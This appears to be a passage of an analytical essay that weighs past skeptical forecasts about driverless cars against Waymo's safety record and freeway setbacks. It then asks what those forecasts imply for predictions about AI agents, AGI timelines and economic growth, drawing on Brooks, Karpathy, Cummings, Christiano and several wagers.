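By January 2023 Brooks could point to the failures of Argo and Amazon's delivery project, and to the decisions of Toyota and Mercedes to keep a driver in the loop. This was good evidence that most entrants would lose their money, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone would ever run a service, because that takes only one success. A forecaster who gave each of ten companies an independent 10 percent chance should have put the chance of at least one success at 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The companies' chances weren't independent, so the right figure was lower, but it was still higher than any single company's chance. Cruise's collapse was partly due to what it had told the authorities,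 which had no bearing on how well Waymo's cars drove.

Skeptics also seem to have underrated the technology. Leonard thought in 2013 that maps and positioning weren't good enough for long trips, and several critics doubted that software trained on examples could cope with unfamiliar situations. Waymo combined detailed maps, three kinds of sensor (cameras, radar and lasers) and driving models that learn from data. It hasn't published how its taxis would do without one of these, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The closest comparison is Tesla, which relies on cameras and has driven less than 1 percent as many unsupervised miles as Waymo. But Tesla also started its taxi service nearly five years later, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

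There is better evidence about particular maneuvers. Shladover listed left turns across traffic among the things that would be hard for computers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the crashes that driverless-car companies reported to the federal government from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was 23 to 46 percent as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Cars that avoid such turns, as Brooks's Cruise did in 2022, would also have fewer of these crashes, so the result doesn't prove that driverless cars turn well. Jang also used a language model to classify the crash reports and had no independent way to check how often it recognized this type.

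### The safety evidence

Shladover thought that testing a car properly would take an impractical number of miles, and Cummings dismissed Google's 2 million miles as far too few. Both were objecting that nobody could yet show the cars were safe, which is no longer true of Waymo's cars on city streets.

The strongest recent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Eric Teoh, its director of statistical services, was the lead author. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains why driverless cars are hard to compare with human drivers. Companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside entering a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so counting everything would make the driverless cars look far too dangerous.

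The researchers took the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation was off. That left 736 crashes. They kept the 22 percent that they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, including 64 in which the car had no driver.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68 percent fewer crashes of this kind, so human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. Waymo's cars were also in 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 85 percent fewer that involved no other vehicle. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San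 Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample was small.

IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can make the same calculation for Tesla or Zoox. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Driverless cars' crashes injured people less often partly because many of the cars were empty. Jang found that 52 percent of the driverless cars' crashes involved an empty car. In the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless cases and 66 percent of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the first figure to 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars affect how severe the crashes look, but they can't explain why driverless cars had fewer crashes.

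Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, or about three instead of 58. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. The company chose the method, but it releases the crash identifiers so that others can check its counts. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used a similar method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper that covers 56.7 million miles. They found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and no type of crash that was significantly more common than with human drivers.

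Insurance claims provide a check on safety that doesn't depend on which crashes are reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of new cars with the latest safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Shladover himself worked on a 2024 comparison of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

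These studies include too few deaths to compare separately with any confidence, and Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, where mistakes are most likely to be fatal.

### Too hopeful about cities

Brooks and Shladover made the opposite error about infrastructure. Both expected somebody to build separate lanes or self-parking garages, and almost nobody tried. Brooks had specifically named the leftmost lane of Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley. By January 2022, crews were rebuilding the left lanes there as toll lanes, with no special provision for driverless cars.

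The garages failed more because no company seemed to want the business than because the technology was lacking. In January 2023, Brooks thought Tesla's software was probably already good enough to park cars in a building with no people in it.

Brooks was too optimistic about cities, which may also explain his worst error of pessimism about the cars. In his 2018 table, the first driverless taxis stop only at marked places, like buses. Between 2027 and 2031, a major city bans parking and human drivers from one of its districts, which he called "the starting point for a turning of the tide." Taxis that pick people up wherever they like come no earlier than 2032. Brooks didn't say that these taxis depended on the ban, but the order suggests that he thought cities would have to make room for the cars before the cars could work freely. Waymo's taxis started working in San Francisco without such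 a ban, among parked vans, cyclists and human drivers.

### Freeways, snow and scale

Skeptics can fairly reply that Waymo's service is still tiny. FutureSearch puts its driving at 6 million miles a week in late November 2026, or about 310 million a year. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo covers about one mile in every 10,000. That small share supports Litman, who forecast shares of all travel, but not Doctorow, who said nobody had come close to making a driverless car.

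The reply about freeways is stronger. Waymo halted its freeway driving in May 2026 and resumed at the end of July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from the state's freeways after its cars drove into construction zones. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets, and on 19 and 20 November it filed recalls covering 4,488 cars.

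A construction zone changes from one night to the next, so the map may be wrong and the cones may be in a pattern new to the software. Critics had predicted this sort of failure for years. Remote staff can't help much at 65 miles an hour, because the car can't stop in its lane to wait for advice. Waymo probably loses business because of the restriction too. After the earlier pause, the company restored freeway access only gradually from the end of July. Its weekly California rides averaged about 9 percent fewer in July and August than in June, then rose 24 percent in September.

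Oreskovic raised the issue of snow in 2022. Driverless cars have barely been tested in it with public passengers, because service in Denver opened only in September. Waymo's published safety figures end in June and cover only Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

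## Whether the skeptics' reasoning applies to AI forecasts

In May 2019 Brooks argued that if driverless cars were going to be late, human-level AI would be later still. Others have since compared the cars with chatbots and with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer largely by themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. Driverless cars worked in demonstrations decades before they carried the public.
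2. Rare situations, the need for reliability and slow deployment caused the delay.
3. Other AI systems face the same obstacles.
4. So the AI that people expect within a few years will also come much later.

People mainly disagree about whether other AI systems face the same obstacles as driverless cars, and for how long. A software agent might meet all the same problems and get past them in three years. Hardly anyone disputes that Ernst Dickmanns's van drove itself on a German freeway 33 years before Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix, or that rare situations and reliability held the cars back, though some companies also quit for financial reasons.

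### Driving as a lower bound

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with human-level abilities of every kind. Brooks reasoned that such a system should be able to drive at least as well as a person, so it can't arrive before a car that drives that well. Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's driverless car project, was then saying that driverless cars would spread onto the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years." Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long, and probably much longer, because he thought driving was a very low bar for it.

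The dates Brooks was arguing against varied widely. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37 percent of survey respondents expected it within five to ten years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029. In a survey for a book by the writer Martin Ford, the average of 18 answers was 2099. Brooks raised that average by answering 2200, and later wished he had said 2300.

Urmson's figure of 30 to 50 years is weaker support than Brooks thought, because it was an estimate of how long the cars would take to spread. A lower bound on when AGI will arrive needs the date of the first car that can drive anywhere. A reader sent Brooks other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the following decades. Brooks fairly answered that the early cars would not be Level 5, and correctly predicted that nobody would have tens of thousands of cars without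 safety drivers by 2021, but neither point turns Urmson's figure into an estimate of when the first such car would arrive.

His inference also holds only for AI that can do everything a person can. A program that did most office work but couldn't drive would not be AGI by this definition, yet it would probably change the economy more than robotaxis will.

### The four time scales

Brooks has since written about this confusion between inventing a technology and spreading it. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he separates four processes that people mix up when they predict what a technology will do and when.

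| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | Neural networks, from the first models in 1943 to the best image labeling in 2012 |
| Hype | Can be very quick | San Francisco buses had no ads for AI agents in mid-2025 and were soon covered in them |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
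| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

Driverless cars are his example of slow hardware. He heard Dickmanns's talk in 1987, rode in one of Google's cars in 2012, and now takes Waymos around San Francisco, but he calls their scale tiny compared with the number of cars in the city.

Brooks doesn't turn these time spans into dates for AI. If deployment of large language models, the software behind chatbots, began with ChatGPT in November 2022, his 20 years would end in 2042. His 50 years for the economy to look different would end in 2072, or in 2092 if they start only once the software is in wide use.

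The software estimate rests on few cases. Linux spread slowly partly because companies would have had to replace the operating systems they already used. A company that already pays for an AI service can get a better model next month without installing anything. Reorganizing its work around the model might still take years, which is the delay Brooks has in mind, but the history of Linux doesn't show how many.

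When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the "this time is different" mistake in all his examples and that the reader wanted to feel special. He offered no measurements. His examples are a good reason to expect slow economic change by default, but someone who suspects that software now spreads faster would need to see figures on recent software to change their mind.

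Brooks also writes that once a technology works in the laboratory, major improvements can come about every six months. His scheme therefore gives no reason to doubt a forecast that next year's AI models will be much better than this year's.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that this would be the "decade of agents," not the year of agents that others in the industry were announcing. He wanted an agent that could do the work of an employee or an intern, and said the existing ones couldn't because they weren't intelligent enough, used computers poorly and didn't remember what people told them.

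Karpathy said he got many of his intuitions from cars. In about 2014, a Waymo prototype gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto. He thought the product was very close, but it took years more. He explained the delay as a "march of nines." A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. Each further nine means a tenth as many failures, and Karpathy thinks each takes the same amount of work.

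Karpathy guessed that Tesla added two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time today would need between five and seven and a half years to reach 99.99 percent. Karpathy didn't do this calculation. He said his forecast of a decade was an intuition from about 15 years of watching people's predictions about AI.

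Karpathy thought that important software needs the same care as driving, because a mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers and the harm is almost unlimited. Patel raised the common objection that a human driver makes a mistake only about once in 400,000 miles, or seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. But he conceded that an agent would write seven years' worth of code in much less time.

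Patel also suggested that car companies had spent much of the delay teaching software to see and to have some common sense. Today's models already have a good deal of both, so putting one into a new job might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that the models carried over to new situations that well, but he accepted Patel's point that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, and said that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world."

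He expected AI to face some of the same social obstacles as driverless cars. Protesters have disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for office software. He also asked who would help the software the way remote staff help the cars.

Two months later Karpathy had changed his opinion of coding agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he did about 80 percent of his coding by hand in November 2025 and left about 80 percent to agents in December. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since."

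This fits poorly with the march of nines, in which progress is steady. Karpathy described the improvement as sudden, and he hadn't seen it coming in October. But the agents he described still couldn't substitute for an employee. He told engineers whose code matters to watch them "like a hawk," because the agents make wrong assumptions, build on them without checking and don't ask when they are confused. They were the equivalent of Level 2 cars, so the ten-year forecast for agents that can work alone is still unresolved.

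### Cummings on chatbots and cars

Missy Cummings compared self-driving cars to chatbots in 2023, after advising the federal road-safety agency. She wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that both guess from statistics, a chatbot the next word and a car the next movement of the steering wheel, and that neither understands the situation.

Much of Cummings's evidence concerns Cruise. In June 2022 one of its cars began a left turn, predicted that an oncoming car would turn as well, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The oncoming car was going too fast to turn and hit it. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of a bus with a joint in the middle. Its software had calculated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct laser readings. She expected language models to fail in the same way when the world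 doesn't match their training data.

The bus crash also supports her point about maintenance. New kinds of buses, scooters and construction zones appear on the streets, and the software has to be updated to handle them. She argued that a language model likewise can't learn about anything new until people have written enough about it. Two years later, Karpathy made the related complaint that agents don't keep learning on the job.

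Cummings was arguing for regulation, and she didn't predict what AI would or wouldn't be able to do by a given date. One of her figures is also out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars were in rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of human drivers, but the peer-reviewed study of Waymo's crashes in 2025 found no significant excess of any crash type. Waymo apparently avoided much of the problem, though nobody has shown that its software understands any more than Cruise's did.

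She also wrote that a language model "may give you nonsense," whereas a self-driving car can kill you. A company will tolerate a fair amount of nonsense from an otherwise useful tool, so it may deploy a chatbot long before it would deploy a car with the same error rate.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano lost about a dozen bets on robotaxis in July 2023. When he conceded them, he compared driverless cars with AI, and he thought AI researchers should learn something from the cars, but not very much.

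His main point was that driving is an unusual job. Most minutes behind the wheel are easy, and the skill lies in not making a mistake in the rare dangerous ones. A driver makes a long series of quick decisions and can't take any of them back, whereas software engineers can test their code, think it over and correct it. In many jobs, he added, the exceptional moments matter because they are opportunities, so a worker can miss a few and still do well.

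Christiano also questioned whether driving is easier than engineering or science. Evolution made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving feels simple, but it might be harder than research for a computer. Computer scientists call this Moravec's paradox. If he is right, Brooks's lower bound is not a useful guide, because software could do an engineer's work before it could drive a car everywhere.

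The order of events so far doesn't settle whether driving or programming is easier to automate. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix five years before Karpathy found that coding agents worked, which suggests that driving was easier, but Waymo's cars were limited to a mapped zone and had years of work on a single task behind them. No car can drive everywhere yet, while the agents can attempt almost any programming job under supervision.

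Christiano thought people were making too much of one example, driverless cars. This is a good objection to the claim that reliability will always take decades, since the skeptics offer almost no other examples. It is a weaker objection to the claim that adoption is slow, which Brooks and Litman support with lists of technologies ranging from electricity to air bags.

He wrote that insiders' opinions also differed between the two fields. The people he met who worked on cars thought his forecast was far too optimistic. The researchers he most respected among those trying to build AGI tended to think he was too pessimistic. That may be because they know more, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose a career building it. He noted that the wider machine-learning field, investors and public intellectuals held similar views in the two cases.

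Christiano also put the chance of transformative AI by July 2033 at roughly 30 percent, defining "transformative" as having as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert would have. He thought he should have given about the same chance in 2016 to robotaxis in ten cities. He wrote that their delay had already lowered his estimate for AI, but not below 30 percent.

He did accept one of the skeptics' main claims. With cars, he had misjudged the gap between a pretty good system and a usable one, and he expected that gap to appear throughout machine learning.

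A car's computer is also small. One of Christiano's readers estimated that Tesla's chip used 36 watts. Over ten hours of driving, that comes to 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or under 1 percent of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer that used ten times as much power would take about 6.5 percent, and one that used a hundred times as much, about 65 percent. The software also has to respond within a fraction of a second. A model in a data center has neither limit, so its developers can keep making it bigger.

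Limited computing power in cars probably explains less of the delay than it seems to. If a bigger computer were all that was missing, a carmaker could have put very expensive ones in a few test cars and demonstrated a car that drives anywhere, but no company has done so.

### What checking can and can't do

A calculation illustrates Christiano's point about checking. Suppose an agent finishes a one-hour task correctly half the time, and its chance of going wrong is the same in every minute. It would then succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of 52 seconds. An agent can therefore look impressive on long tasks and still be useless for work that must be right 99 times in 100.

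Now suppose a test can check whether the work is right. The agent can then retry the one-hour task whenever it fails, and if the tries are independent, it has a 99.2 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁷) of succeeding at least once in seven tries. A car can't rely on retries in this way, because if it hits someone while turning left, making the turn again doesn't undo the harm.

The error rate in accepted work depends on how good the test is. Suppose half of the agent's attempts are correct, and the test passes all of those and one in ten of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, it will accept 50 correct ones and 5 wrong ones, so about 9 percent of the accepted work will be wrong, however many times the agent tries. To lower that to 0.1 percent, the test has to catch about 999 of every 1,000 wrong attempts.

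Christiano is therefore right about work with a dependable test, such as writing a program that must produce a known result. The skeptics are closer to being right about work where errors are hard to spot. Karpathy complained in early 2026 that agents had stopped making simple mistakes and now made subtle conceptual ones, which tests tend to miss. A person then has to read the work, so the employer saves less labor than one would expect from the agent's speed.

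### The wager of 2022

Some people doubted short AI timelines (forecasts of AGI or something close to it within a few years) strongly enough to bet against them. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a post that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30 percent. They listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen by a deadline.

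| Event | State when last reported |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | Happened |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Happened |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Happened |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Happened |
| A training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent, or using more than 10³⁰ calculations | Unclear |
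| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at near human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests | Had not happened |
| Tesla's software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Had not happened |

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030 they asked for three-to-one odds in their favor, so anyone who accepted had to think the chance of two or more events was above 75 percent. Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the earlier deadline.

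Barnett, who later reviewed his mistakes in detail, had not looked closely at the tests before betting on them. Guessing gets 25 percent on MMLU, and scores had been rising fast. He estimated that about 80 percent of the MATH problems needed little insight, and the programming test accepted some incorrect programs. Christiano had made much the same mistake with robotaxis, but in the other direction.

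The two remaining events both involve the physical world, as Karpathy's remark about bits would suggest. The Tesla condition is also stricter than it looks. The car must be able to drive between any two legal places in the country, in the weather people normally drive in, and a major mistake includes anything that would have kept it from arriving. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote help about 490 times per 100,000 miles, but nobody has published how many of those stops would count as major mistakes.

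Some readers objected at the time that the bet did not test the right claim, because a person could think two of these events were likely and still give dangerous AI only a 30 percent chance. Barnett answered that he saw "a huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He later wrote that over two years his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically changes human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

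Losing the bet therefore shows that Barnett and Besiroglu forecast test scores poorly. It is weak evidence about whether dangerous or economically transformative AI is close, which is what they were trying to bet on.

### Brooks's AI forecasts of 2018

Brooks made his dated predictions about AI and robotics on the same day as his car forecasts. The table marks how the main ones stood in December 2026, and the marks are not Brooks's own.

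| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press starts to run stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Too vague |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Open |
| A conversational agent that keeps track of context over a long time and doesn't fall into obvious patterns | In the lab NET 2023, in use 2025 | Roughly right, or still open |
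| A robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door | In the lab NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Lab date right; Brooks has called the other early |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | In the lab NET 2026, on sale NET 2030 | Lab date right; sale date open |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Called early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
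| An AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence as a six-year-old understands people's | NIML | Open |

How Brooks's "next big thing" prediction fared depends on whether large language models count as going beyond deep learning. Technically they are a form of deep learning, and Brooks treats them in his essay on time scales as the latest product of the same line of research. If they don't count, nothing had replaced deep learning by 2023, so his earliest date was right, but something has to replace it by the end of 2027 for his prediction to hold. If they do count, they became the agreed next big thing in the months after ChatGPT's release, which came one month before his earliest date, and Brooks could fairly claim to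 have forecast the timing well.

But his other statements suggest that he didn't foresee what happened. He expected press stories about the end of deep learning by 2020, and expected investors to want more than "X + Deep Learning" in 2021 or later. A few articles would make the press forecast correct, even though deep learning went on to produce the chatbots. Both forecasts are about what people would say or want, so a reader can learn little from them about what the technology would be able to do.

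The forecast about conversational agents is the only useful one about software. Today's chatbots can follow a long discussion, so a generous judge would accept the dates of 2023 for the laboratory and 2025 for general use, but a strict judge would cite Karpathy's complaint in October 2025 that the models don't remember what people tell them.

Brooks's predictions about robots held up best. He wrote in July 2026 that nobody had a solid demonstration of even one of the tasks involved in caring for elderly people, and that package robots were not much closer than in 2019. He thought he had been too optimistic because he had assumed that governments would pay for the research. He also called his dates for the household robot "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one in a laboratory. A delay can't make a NET (no earlier than) date wrong, so he was evidently treating 2030 and 2035 as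 the years when he expected the robots to arrive.

### Capability, unsupervised use and economic growth

The comparison with cars is least useful for forecasting capability, meaning what AI can do in a test or with a person watching. The skeptics themselves say that cars could drive long before anyone would sell a ride in one. If AI follows the same pattern, impressive abilities should come early, and the wait for commercial use should come afterward. The outcome of the 2022 wager fits this. Brooks therefore needs grounds other than this comparison for predicting AGI in 2300.

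Driverless cars are a better guide to when AI will work without supervision. Google's project opened to the public in part of one metropolitan area in 2020, 11 years after it began and about six years after Karpathy's perfect ride. If coding agents reached the stage of that ride in December 2025 and needed another six to 11 years, some would be working alone on limited tasks between about 2031 and 2036. This is only one case, though, and most of the differences between cars and software that Patel and Christiano pointed out would help software get there sooner.

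The wait will also vary much more between jobs than it did between cities. An agent that sorts photographs can be wrong one time in 50 without doing much harm, and some such agents hardly need supervision now. An agent that changes a hospital's prescription records must be far more reliable, and people may not notice its mistakes in time. As with robotaxis, the first services in such fields will probably work within narrow limits and have staff available to help, and people will then argue about whether they count as autonomous.

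For a forecast of economic change to come true, both of these things must happen and businesses must then change how they work. Cummings recalled that about ten years earlier, when IBM's Watson system was famous, people feared rapid job losses in medicine and some AI experts wanted to stop training radiologists. The job losses didn't come. Karpathy told Patel that he expected even AGI to blend into the roughly 2 percent annual growth of the past two and a half centuries, since he could not find a sudden jump in the growth figures from any earlier invention. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution had raised growth from 0.2 percent to 2 percent, and that Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10 percent a year for decades.

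*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on this question that five people agreed in August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if real output per person in the United States rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The rise must be above the previous peak, so recovery from a slump won't count. They have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

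At those odds, MacAskill's side needs only a better than 20 percent chance of winning to expect a profit, so its members may well think they will probably lose. They might want a somewhat higher chance, because the winnings would matter less to them in a country that was getting rich so quickly.

The bet's deadline is December 2033, five months after the date in Christiano's forecast. Suppose someone accepts his 30 percent chance of transformative AI by July 2033 and thinks that only such AI could produce growth of 15 percent. MacAskill's side of the bet is worth taking only if that growth has at least a 20 percent chance of happening by the deadline. This person would therefore have to think that transformative AI, if it arrives by July, has at least a two-in-three chance of producing the growth by December. Brooks, who thinks a new technology needs more than 50 years of wide use to reshape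 an economy, would presumably put that chance close to zero.
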